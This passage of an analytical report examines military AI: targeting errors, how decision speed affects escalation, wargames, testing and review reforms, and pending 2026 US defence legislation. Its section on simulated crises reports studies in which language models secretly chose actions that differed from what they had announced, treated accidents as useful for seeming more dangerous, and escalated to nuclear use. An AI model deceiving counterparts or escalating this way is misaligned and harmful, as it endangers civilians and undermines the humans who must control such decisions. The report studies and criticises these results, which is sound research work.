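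Commanders' choices can matter more than any operator's bias. Israel used an AI system called Lavender to search for suspected militants in Gaza, and according to early reports, operators had only seconds to approve each strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had decided to accept. If a commander accepts a one-in-ten chance that a target is wrong, operators who carefully follow that rule will still attack many wrong targets.

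Supporters also say that AI can reduce harm to civilians overall. It might, if better identification prevents more mistakes than a faster pace adds. Suppose officers working without AI strike 1,000 targets and 2% are wrong, which makes 20 mistakes. If AI halves the error rate but commanders strike 5,000 targets, there are 50 mistakes, so more civilians are in danger even though each strike is safer. A commander could reply that the extra strikes save lives by ending the war sooner, which is sometimes true but very hard to prove.

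Settling the matter would require comparing mistakes in strikes that used AI with mistakes in strikes that didn't, but the military apparently can't make that comparison. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths, asked about a man whom American forces had unintentionally killed in Iraq in February 2024, during strikes that an official had said used AI targeting. A military spokesperson replied that the military cannot tell whether specific strikes relied on machine learning. Without a record of which strikes did, neither Central Command nor its critics have a good way to show whether its software protects or endangers civilians.

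## Does speed make escalation harder to control?

American forces hit the school in Minab during a war that their government had chosen to start, but a similar mistake in a crisis with China could start a war by accident. That would be inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows more severe than either side intended. Speed probably makes it more likely where automated systems on both sides can act before anyone in charge understands what is happening. Most of the evidence comes from theory and simulations, because no crisis has yet occurred between two nuclear powers that both relied heavily on AI.

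Decision speed matters most for controlling escalation, but fielding speed also matters indirectly, because a hastily fielded system is more likely to contain a fault that triggers escalation.

### How a small incident could grow

GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* covers a talk about a 2019 article by Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, that was one of the first full accounts of the problem. Horowitz examined how autonomous weapons would affect arms races, deterrence and wartime escalation, focusing on their high speed and reduced human control. Altmann and Sauer (2017) had already argued, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, that such weapons would cause an arms race and make crises more dangerous. Altmann and Sauer belong to a group that campaigns for arms control of robots, but most of their reasoning about crises doesn't depend on wanting a ban.

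The simplest danger of speed is that leaders have less time to think. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow. President Kennedy's advisers had already agreed that if a U-2 was shot down, the Air Force should attack the missile site responsible. Kennedy decided to wait, and the two governments reached a settlement the next day. An automatic order to return fire would probably have killed Soviet soldiers while Kennedy was still finding out what had happened.

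Time also helped people to recognise false alarms. Altmann and Sauer recall that Cold War warning systems falsely signalled an attack because of sunlight on clouds and, in another case, a training tape loaded by accident. Each time, people were able to check and hold back because a ballistic missile took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and a bomber took hours.

Automated weapons might not leave that much time. Suppose two swarms of armed drones are flying close together during a crisis. A swarm that waits for a person to decide may be destroyed first, so its software has to choose within a fraction of a second whether to evade or shoot. If the software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and fires, the other swarm comes under real attack and fires back, even though its own software has made no error. Neither army can test this interaction properly, because neither has the other's software.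 The American military can test how its own swarm reacts to a glint, but not how a Chinese swarm would react to the American one.

Another danger is the fear of being struck first. Experts convened by RAND worried that AI would get much better at finding hidden missiles, according to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018). A government that expects to lose its missiles in the first hour of a war has a reason to use them before then. Altmann and Sauer add that the mere possibility of a strike on their missiles would make nuclear powers more nervous, even if no rival could carry one out. In NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz predicts that leaders who doubt their nuclear forces would survive an attack are more likely to automate them. If he is right, fast American conventional weapons could lead a rival to remove some of the people who can now keep a false alarm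 from causing a nuclear launch.

Finally, machines may misread signals or fail to send them. Governments in a crisis often move ships or put aircraft on alert to show they are serious, then pull some back to show they want to talk. A captain who sees an opposing ship turn away can guess why. Software that only looks for signs of attack may ignore the turn, and an uncrewed boat may not radio a warning that a captain would have sent.

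Uncrewed systems can also make restraint easier. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due, saying that killing perhaps 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might well have decided otherwise if a pilot had died. But he also had several hours to change his mind, which he wouldn't have had if software had chosen the response.

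### The flash crash comparison

Writers on this subject often compare rapid escalation to the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. American share prices fell by about 9% that day, much of it within minutes, then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. High-speed trading programs, each reacting to the others' sales, played an essential part in the fall.

Altmann and Sauer also mention a clearer example of the mechanism. In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon let software set their prices for an out-of-print biology textbook. One program set its price at about 1.27 times the other seller's, and the other set its price just below the first seller's. Each round of changes raised both prices by about 27%, until one copy was on sale for $23.7 million. Either program would have passed a test on its own, but the fault arose from their combination, which nobody had tested.

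The comparison fails in some important ways. Stock exchanges can halt trading, and in 2010 an automatic five-second pause in a key futures market helped stop the fall. The exchanges then cancelled thousands of trades made at the most absurd prices, but nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. As Altmann and Sauer point out, there is also no authority above the United States and China that can order both to stop. Trading programs interact every day, so their owners learn from many small failures, while rival swarms might interact for the first time during a crisis.

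The comparison with trading is too alarming, because war is slower in other respects. Drones take time to reach their targets, launchers run out of missiles, and a government has to give many orders to turn a skirmish into a general war. A military flash crash would more likely be a short clash that kills sailors on both sides and leaves the two governments a few hours to decide how to respond. The danger would then depend heavily on whether leaders could find out that the clash was an accident.

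### Wargames with people

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND reported on a wargame in which people commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation the players hadn't intended. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve. This seems unwise, because a commander who hands more decisions to software has less control over what happens next. The rival may also miss the signal, since a drone looks much the same from outside whether or not a person is controlling it.

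Human players still found ways to use the machines sensibly. RAND concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, but that replacing crews with machines wouldn't necessarily look like a weaker commitment to an ally. The study was a single exploratory game, with no version using slower systems for comparison. It shows that speed can cause unintended escalation among people trying to manage a crisis, but not how often it does.

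CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two exercises in 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players led Green State, an invented country whose nuclear-armed rival was threatening one of its allies. The researchers randomly assigned players to two groups. One group received an intelligence estimate of how much AI the rival used, and the other was told that this was unknown. Both groups otherwise faced the same scenario, in which the rival's moves followed a script that grew steadily more violent over three rounds.

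In the opening round, each player picked three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. The two groups made similar choices, with no statistically significant difference. More than 60% of the players in each group combined several kinds of pressure, and nobody relied on military force alone. CSIS concluded that AI isn't inherently escalatory, and criticised earlier writers for relying on scenarios they had never tested.

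That criticism is fair, but the conclusion goes too far. With 29 players in two groups, the test could have detected only a large difference. More importantly, the researchers varied what players knew about the rival's AI, not how fast events moved. Players also met and talked before choosing, which critics fear people won't have time to do. These discussions may be more informative than the choices. Players who didn't know the rival's capabilities put more effort into diplomacy and wanted both sides to understand each other's AI. Some worried that the rival's warning software would mistake their extra surveillance flights for preparations to attack.

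### Language models in simulated crises

Since 2024 researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary countries. In the best-known early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), each model played all eight countries at once over 14 turns, choosing from actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. According to Stanford HAI's summary, all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. The most erratic model was the only one not trained with human feedback, the usual method of making a model follow instructions.

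*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a two-move game about a crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the rest, the models differed systematically from the experts and from each other. The models' aggressiveness changed depending on whether the researchers asked them to imagine the players' discussion or just to state a decision. Telling a model about the players' backgrounds didn't make it behave as people with those backgrounds would.

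Both studies are out of date because they tested models that developers have long since replaced. The studies' methods are still useful, though, and the problem has not disappeared in newer models.

#### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one they had announced. The possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, which counted as 1,000 on a scale the models couldn't see. Twelve games had a deadline, and the side that was behind at that point lost permanently.

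The deadline made a great difference to two of the models.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2, games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 17% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, median of the highest level it reached | 175 | 900 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, games won against other models | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

Because GPT-5.2 had shown restraint earlier, Claude predicted that it would continue to do so and was unprepared when it escalated near the end. Testing GPT-5.2 without a deadline would have been a badly misleading guide to how it behaved with one. Payne therefore recommends testing models under different time pressures. But his deadlines limited the number of turns, not the time for thinking, so they resemble a closing window of opportunity more than a demand for an answer in ten seconds. The deadlines also came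 with particular scenarios, and he acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the two.

Payne also built accidents into the game. Occasionally the computer replaced a side's chosen action with a more violent one, and only that side knew the change was unintentional. Accidents happened in 86% of games. GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, but twice it chose an action so close to it that an accident turned that action into all-out war. In their written reasoning, some models treated their own accident as an opportunity because it made them look more dangerous than they were.

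Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks for which Payne could track the response. No model ever chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

There is good reason not to treat the models in Payne's games as stand-ins for presidents. In most of the games, at least one model escalated to the level of tactical nuclear use. Real leaders have gone through several nuclear crises since 1945 without using a nuclear weapon, and they made concessions in some of them. Models don't fear death or have to answer to voters, and they may have learned from stories in their training text to expect a nuclear crisis to end in a strike.

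#### The same question asked five times

In the largest recent study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight American and Chinese models simpler questions, based on 151 scenarios written by specialists. The team produced 9,514 versions of the scenarios by changing the country that was asking for advice and adding sentences about the danger to it. Each model answered every version five times, for about 380,000 answers in total.

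In the scenarios about escalation, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers. They recommended threatening or using them in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. On average, they did so in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Telling the models that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised that rate by 4 to 8 percentage points for three of the eight models.

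The inconsistency of the answers is the most worrying result for a military staff. All five answers to an identical question agreed in only 43% of the escalation cases. In 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike at least once and something milder at least once. Two officers could therefore ask the same program the same question, and only one might be advised to threaten or use nuclear weapons. An officer who asked only once would have no way of knowing that the advice could change.

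Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, and they note that experts disagree too. Their multiple-choice questions didn't include options such as asking for more information or consulting an ally. When they added "None of the above" in a small sample, models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers. They also warn that a model may behave differently within a tool that has its own instructions and documents.

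The people who set up such a tool can influence its behaviour. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple, non-technical changes substantially reduced escalation in a wargame from an earlier study. It concludes that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. The reduction is encouraging, but somebody has to test the finished tool to find out whether the changes worked.

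We can't infer much from this about what a real commander would do with a model's advice. An officer might dismiss a reckless suggestion, or come to see nuclear threats as a normal option after reading them on a screen every day. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that researchers should calibrate AI players and run wargames more like scientific experiments. The most useful experiment would give experienced officers the same crisis with and without a model's advice, and vary how long they have to decide. No one seems to have published such an experiment on nuclear escalation.

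### Could faster AI make a crisis safer?

The most important reply from defenders of military AI is that better information can give leaders more time. If software recognises an incoming missile five minutes sooner, or quickly identifies a suspicious radar track that would have taken analysts an hour, the president has longer to think. CSIS argues that writers on inadvertent escalation often overlook this. The argument is strong because many past scares came from bad information.

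But the extra minutes help only if the information is reliable, which is hard to achieve for rare events. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system examines 100 suspicious signals a day and wrongly reports an attack once in every 100,000. Over 50 years it would raise about 18 false alarms. If one real attack also occurred in that time and the system caught it, about 95% of its alarms would still be false. Officers who knew this would check every alarm carefully, but they might not if they knew only that the system was "99.999% accurate". Testers can measure the false alarm rate fairly well by running the software on years of ordinary data, but they have few or no real attacks to show how often it would miss one.

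Visible military strength may also prevent a crisis from starting. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation can make nuclear threats more credible because it leaves people less room to back down. Even a badly tested weapon can frighten a rival, but to deter one safely it must also hold fire when the rival holds back. If Chinese leaders think an American system might attack them anyway, they gain less from restraint. The promise to hold fire therefore depends on careful testing.

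Automation could be limited to defence. A gun that shoots down missiles needs to react within seconds, and if it fires at nothing, it usually wastes only ammunition. Such weapons may also calm a crisis, because a captain who trusts the ship's defences has less reason to shoot first. This is probably the best argument for fast decisions, and it is consistent with the exemptions in Directive 3000.09. But the argument depends on the system telling a missile from an aircraft, which the Patriot batteries in Iraq failed to do. A rival may also doubt that a defensive system is only for defence. Altmann and Sauer mention reports that Russia was alarmed by an American idea of using stealthy drones against missiles, since drones that can wait near a launch site could also attack it.

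The last reply is that slowness can be dangerous too. If Chinese forces could destroy American ones before commanders had time to respond, American leaders might feel they had to strike early. Matching China's speed would remove some of that pressure. This argument doesn't depend much on testing, because it concerns what leaders believe about their chances. But greater American speed could put Chinese leaders under the same pressure. A country that spreads its aircraft over more bases, hides its launchers and keeps submarines at sea can wait without losing its ability to respond, and these measures don't threaten the other side in the same way. Horowitz also told the audience at NTI that fighting at machine speed can bring defeat sooner, as well as victory.

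### What rivals have agreed so far

Rivals can also lower these risks by agreement. The clearest joint statement so far came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now said something similar, all but Israel and North Korea. These are statements of intent, with no inspections. They also cover only the final decision, so a president could keep full control of it and still rely on a warning or a list of options that a faulty model had produced.

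Wider agreements have lost support. The United States endorsed the declarations on responsible military AI at the summits in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did.

The two governments have made more progress with each other. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, one open question was how to stop an accident from being mistaken for an attack, according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Negotiators then proposed a system for the governments to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, Lim and Kok reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). At the time, Washington was accusing Chinese companies of stealing American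 AI.

After the summit, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a regular dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost the same wording from the Chinese government. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

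Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement goes well beyond nuclear weapons, but it is much vaguer than the 2024 statement. Bessent referred to both "any military decisions" and "major" military actions. The first wording would rule out a ship's gun that automatically fires at missiles, while the second would allow nearly everything either country is known to be building. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

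Both armies could probably claim to comply with the understanding already, since even a hurried approval involves a person. It still matters for the American debate. In June Trump justified faster adoption partly by saying competitors field AI with little regard for human oversight, but five months later his treasury secretary presented China as a partner in requiring such oversight. The promise is unverified, so it isn't evidence of how the PLA behaves, but it suggests the two governments see a shared interest in keeping some decisions slow.

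A channel for discussing incidents would address the problem in Payne's games, where only one side knew that an attack was an accident, but it works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, just after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for regular talks so that officials know each other before they need to call.

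The caller must also be believable, since a government that had attacked on purpose would claim it was an accident too. Altmann and Sauer propose that weapons carry a "glass box" that securely records the data passing between the machine and its operators. They meant it for checking treaty compliance, but the same record could help one government show another that a drone had malfunctioned. Without that record, American officials might not know in the first hours of a crisis why their own system had fired.

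## Can review be made faster without being made weaker?

Some safeguards add almost no review time, such as having a weapon record why it fired. Most proposals for faster review involve some trade-off, and few armed forces have published results. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine and computer security.

### Stricter review for riskier uses

Officials could spend most of their review time where a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose the Pentagon has 50 new AI tools, five of which help to choose targets. If a full review takes 200 staff-days and a short one takes ten, full reviews of all 50 would take 10,000 staff-days. Full reviews of the five and short ones of the rest would take 1,450. The central test office has only 46 people left, so it might not have time to examine the five properly if it gave every tool a full review.

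Britain's Ministry of Defence works roughly this way under JSP 936, its rules for "dependable" AI, published in November 2024. Each major part of the ministry must name a senior officer responsible for AI. Teams assess the ethical risks of their projects, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people, up to ministers in the most serious cases. The rules apply to AI in general and cover a system from planning through training and testing to use. A British model that drafts strike plans would therefore need a formal assessment, while Directive 3000.09 doesn't require one for an equivalent American model.

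JSP 936 doesn't replace the legal review of weapons. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires Britain to carry out that review, so a British defence secretary can't waive it like an internal rule. The United States has not ratified the protocol. The ministry doesn't appear to have published how long its AI assessments take or how often they change a project. JSP 936 is a useful model of a procedure, but there is little public evidence yet of how well it works.

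Congress has moved in the same direction, telling the Pentagon in the 2026 defence act to create a standard assessment for AI models, with levels based on "ultimate use case-based risk". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, criticise lawmakers for leaving that phrase undefined. They also think the schedule may be too slow for AI, since the assessment framework isn't due until June 2027 and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems.

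A system counts as "major" only if it is in operational use and at least 500 people in the department use it each year. By that test, a program that summarises emails for 100,000 staff is major, and one that proposes targets to 20 officers is not. The number of users is easy to count, but it is a poor guide to how much harm a mistake could do.

Sorting by risk can also fail because a team has a reason to describe its own project as low-risk, and because officers may later use a model to suggest targets when it was approved only for summarising reports. Someone outside the team should therefore check samples of both the ratings and what people ask the software to do.

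### Continuous testing and advance approval

A single big test before fielding works better for a torpedo than for software that changes every month. Under continuous testing, engineers run automatic tests on every change and keep monitoring the system in use. The Pentagon already allows this for network security. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, got a continuous authorization to operate in 2018. In February 2022 the department set conditions for other teams to get the same authorization, including constant monitoring, active defence against intruders and a secure process for building software. A team that meets them can release an update within days, or even hours, without applying for a new authorization.

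Continuous testing can save months on each update, but it works better for security than for targeting. A scanner can detect a known flaw in code immediately. If a planning model recommends the wrong building, the military may take weeks to discover the mistake or never discover it. Continuous testing of such a model therefore depends on people who investigate strikes and report their findings to the testers.

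A final test also requires someone outside the programme to decide, on a known date, whether the evidence is good enough. When results arrive continuously, there may never be an obvious moment to refuse approval. Officials can partly solve this by setting limits beforehand, such as requiring a return to the system's previous version if serious errors rise above a certain rate.

Medical regulators go further and approve some changes in advance. In 2022 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clear authority to accept a "predetermined change control plan". In the plan, the maker of software that reads X-rays, for instance, describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what harm they could do. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

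A similar plan for the tank-hunting swarm might allow any change to its radios or navigation that passes a fixed set of tests, as well as better recognition of the tanks already on its target list. Adding trucks to the list, flying over towns or removing the abort command would need a new senior review. Under Directive 3000.09, officials have to judge each time whether a change is big enough to need a new review. Setting these limits in advance would avoid that argument and let engineers plan around them.

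Small changes can add up, however. Suppose a rule allows each update to reduce the swarm's accuracy by up to one percentage point. After ten updates, drones that identified 95% of tanks correctly could identify only 85%, though no update broke the rule. Testers can prevent this by comparing each update with the version that officials originally approved, rather than with the previous one.

Advance approval is harder with language models. A new model usually replaces the old one completely, and the company may not disclose how its training differed. Officials would therefore have to define the approved range by the tool's permitted uses and required performance, rather than by which lines of code may change.

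### Deadlines for reviewers

Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA fees that fund more reviewers, and in return the agency has aimed to decide most applications within a set time. Approvals became much faster. But in 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved shortly before their deadlines were more likely to leave the market later for safety reasons. The FDA disputed some of their data, and those drugs may have taken longer to review because they were harder to evaluate. It is still plausible that a reviewer running out of time approves something they would have rejected after another month of questions.

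Whether a deadline weakens review depends largely on what happens when it is missed. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an overworked office will approve files it hasn't read. If the case goes to a more senior official instead, the delay becomes visible and the review still takes place. The drug deadlines also came with money for reviewers, whereas Hegseth halved the central test office, and setting deadlines with fewer testers will tend to produce easier tests.

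Companies spend months looking for an official who can authorize their software, and deadlines would do little to shorten that search. A central directory of those officials would probably save more time without weakening any check.

### Shared test ranges

Sharing test ranges and results may be the easiest reform to defend. It could shorten the Navy's waits for ships and targets. If the Army and the Air Force accept the same jamming trial, a drone maker needs to pass it only once. NATO's innovation accelerator, DIANA, already gives start-ups access to test centres across the alliance. In 2025 Ukraine's defence technology agency, Brave1, began inviting foreign companies to send weapons for trials at the front, where they face Russian jamming.

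Congress has ordered a software version of this. The 2026 act set up a task force on AI "sandboxes", isolated computing environments where staff can try out models without affecting operational systems. Basumallik and colleagues praise the attention to training but point out that the law includes little about how to move a successful experiment into real operations. Sandboxes could therefore help people learn faster, but they might not speed up approval.

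The main risk of a shared range is that everyone prepares for the same test. If the range never simulates a certain kind of jamming, every drone that passes may have the same weakness, and an enemy that finds it in one could exploit it in all of them. Testers can keep some scenarios secret and change them regularly, though this makes results a little harder to compare from year to year.

### A model that changes every 30 days

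Suppose an army headquarters uses a language model to draft strike plans, and the supplier replaces the model every 30 days. A full operational test takes two months, so its results would always describe a model the headquarters no longer uses. If nobody tests the new models, officers will discover their faults while planning real strikes. The table shows one way to divide the work.

| What testers check | How much to repeat for each new model |
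|---|---|
| Answers to 5,000 questions with known answers | All, automatically |
| Resistance to false or planted reports | All, automatically, with some new traps each month |
| Consistency when asked the same question repeatedly, with and without a deadline | All, automatically |
| Quality of complete strike plans | A random sample of 300, which experienced officers grade |
| Whether officers notice the model's mistakes | A few short sessions, with the full test twice a year |
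| User permissions, activity records and the switch back to the old model | A quick automatic check, with the full test whenever these parts change |
| A new use, such as sending targets directly to launchers | The full test and any required reviews before anyone starts |

The automatic tests could run overnight. They should include repeated questions and deadlines because the crisis simulations by Jensen and Payne showed that models can contradict themselves and become more aggressive when time is running out. A sensible rule would reject any model that does clearly worse in a few critical categories, however good its average score is. For example, a new model might answer 93% of all questions correctly, up from 90%, but fall from 95% to 85% on questions about schools and hospitals.

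Computers can't yet be trusted to judge a whole strike plan unless people check many of their judgements, so officers grade a sample. If they find no serious errors in 300 randomly chosen plans, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all plans contain one. A model with a 1% error rate would produce 300 clean plans only about 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. With 30 clean plans, they could rule out only rates above about 10%. At 20 minutes per plan, grading 300 takes 100 hours, or two and a half working days for five officers.

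Even a sample with no errors leaves some danger. A headquarters that drafts 100 plans a day with an error rate just under 1% will get nearly one seriously faulty plan a day, which the approving officers still have to catch. The sample also has to resemble the messy reports of a real war.

If the automatic tests take two days, the grading three and the decision two, the headquarters gets each model a week late. The delay does little harm because the headquarters still has last month's model. One section of the staff could then use the new version for a few days before the rest switch.

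The headquarters could also skip some versions. If it adopted only every third model, it would never be much more than three months behind, and testers would have three times as long for each. Hegseth wants the newest models available within 30 days of release, but a targeting staff needn't adopt every model made available for office work. Officials would need a faster way to approve any version that fixed a dangerous fault, because skipping it would be a mistake.

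All this requires people who can write new questions, grade plans and keep the test material away from suppliers. The Pentagon would have to pay for that staff and equipment before it saved time on each model. If it automates its tests mainly to employ fewer testers, it will probably reuse the same 5,000 questions until every model passes them.

### Waivers that expire

Waiving a check saves the time it would have taken. In a real emergency that can matter a great deal, as it did for the armoured vehicles in Iraq, but a waiver that nobody revisits can become routine. A careful waiver would name the official who accepted the risk, end on a fixed date and require the programme to complete the missing test later.

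Congress has adopted part of this design. Trump signed the 2026 defence act on 18 December 2025 (Wilson, 2025, *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*). Section 1061 made the duty to report waivers of Directive 3000.09 within 30 days a permanent part of the law on the armed forces. The duty also covers "any successor directive", so the Pentagon can't avoid it by renaming the rules. The notice must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex. The law doesn't require anyone to publish the notice.

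The duty to notify Congress hardly delays the programme because the notice can follow the waiver, but this also means troops could use the weapon for up to a month before Congress hears about it. The Pentagon must also state how long it expects the waiver to last but doesn't have to end it then. If officials issue a one-year waiver in 2027 and keep extending it until 2031, the section requires only the original notice. Basumallik and colleagues recommend a further notice for each extension and regular updates on waivers with no end date. They add that waivers from earlier years might not appear in the Pentagon's annual list of autonomous weapons.

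The section also applies only when a weapon's senior review is waived. If a new version of the directive exempted more weapons from that review, they would need no waivers, and Congress would receive no notices about them. Congress would still learn of the new version, because the Pentagon must report changes to the directive within 30 days. The section doesn't cover the Barrier Removal Board's waivers of other internal rules either.

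### What the 2027 defence bills would change

The House and Senate have each included AI rules in their versions of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the yearly defence policy bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version, *S. 4784* (2026), is more demanding. The committee approved it in June by 18 votes to 9, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

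The Senate text would turn the review process in Directive 3000.09 into law and add testing criteria. Operators would have to be able to supervise a covered system, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control if it failed. The military would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. According to the Arms Control Association, most of this language comes from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The committee also told the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it was not trying to keep autonomous weapons out of the forces.

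Some of these requirements would take little time and help a good deal. The military apparently can't say which of its past strikes relied on machine learning. Records of target selection would make this much easier to determine for the systems they cover. Recording a model's "logic" is harder. Software can store the picture it received, the target it chose and its confidence, but a language model's explanation of its choice may not describe how it made that choice.

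The committee would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Aviation offers an encouraging precedent. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of dangerous incidents from American pilots and others, who get some protection from penalties in return. Near misses are valuable because they reveal a fault before it kills anyone. But a drone crew that expects punishment for reporting one will probably keep quiet, so the repository's usefulness depends on how the Pentagon treats those who report.

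Another clause would bar AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would still allow AI to help with warnings or with the list of options a president sees. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a separate ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, but the committee didn't include it.

The committee's proposal would give the Pentagon's central test office the job of ensuring that these systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If Congress passes these duties and also accepts the Pentagon's requested cut to the office's budget, review could become both slower and weaker, because fewer testers would have more weapons to test.

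#### The House version

The House bill, H.R. 8800, leaves more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including Directive 3000.09, compared with the 90 days Trump allowed in June. The new policy would have to preserve commanders' existing responsibility for the use of force and include procedures to identify the people who authorise, supervise and stop an attack.

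That last requirement is stricter than it may sound, because an investigator can check the name of the officer who could have stopped an attack, while "appropriate levels of human judgment" can mean many things. Naming the officer still wouldn't ensure that they had enough time or information to stop the attack.

In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) describes the House as generally friendlier to industry and the Senate as sometimes more rigid. Field also notes that lawmakers worry the Pentagon hasn't used the flexible buying powers Congress has already given it. If they are right, removing more rules may not speed up deployment much.

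The Senate provision would codify the directive, making its safeguards harder to drop. But the directive has always allowed weapons that select targets without a person approving each shot. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer therefore go too far when they write that the provision would effectively override Trump's June order by preventing the removal of people from the "kill chain". Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Senate text also doesn't directly address the existing waiver process, so officials might not know whether they could still use it in an emergency. Congress should settle that before a war starts.

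#### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The House passed its version of the defense bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reported that most Democrats opposed it because of the war in Iran. A week earlier, Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version for the same reason. The vote to take it up was 50 to 46, and POGO (2026) noted that negotiators might have to work from the committee's text alone. House leaders had also arranged to attach a disputed bill on voter identification, and none of these disputes was mainly about AI.

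In October, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), from the liberal Center for American Progress, urged lawmakers to keep strong AI safeguards in the final bill. On 3 December John Thune, the Senate majority leader, began moving a shell bill that could carry the defence bill along with money to keep the government open. According to Rosenberg and Rainey's *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (2026), he said the defence bill had "come together" well enough to pass if attached to another measure.

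On 7 December the two chambers were still divided, with senators preparing to release a combined package and House leaders preferring to pass a plain funding bill before the 11 December deadline and perhaps turn to the defence bill a week later (Political Wire, *Thune Eyes ‘Megadeal’ as Shutdown Looms*, 2026). The Senate's package depended on a compromise that would end funding for offensive operations against Iran and pay for new munitions (Rosenberg, *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*, 2026).

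No final text was public as of 7 December, so it isn't yet clear which AI clauses will survive. Some statement of human responsibility seems likely to, because both versions contain one. The nuclear clause also has a good chance, since members of both parties sought a similar ban in 2023. The Senate's detailed rules on records and manual control seem less likely to survive, because the House preferred to let the Pentagon write its own policy. If Congress passes nothing before its term ends on 3 January, both bills will expire and a House with a Democratic majority will write the next one.

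### Law or policy?

A law is harder to remove than executive policy for people who want speed. Biden's 2024 framework prohibited taking people out of nuclear launch decisions. Trump could rescind the whole framework with one signature, but he would need Congress to repeal a law. A law also gives companies and allies some assurance that the rules will outlast the current secretary.

Senator Rounds, the Republican who chairs the Senate's cybersecurity subcommittee, told NOTUS that AI policies go out of date within months. That is a serious objection to writing technical details into law. If Congress had set a required accuracy score for language models in 2024, every current model might pass easily, making the test much less useful.

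The 2027 defence policy bill has been stuck for months over Iran, spending and voter identification. If an AI clause turned out to endanger troops, a similar dispute could delay the correction. But Congress has approved a defence policy bill 65 years in a row, which gives it a more regular chance to correct mistakes than it has in most areas of law.

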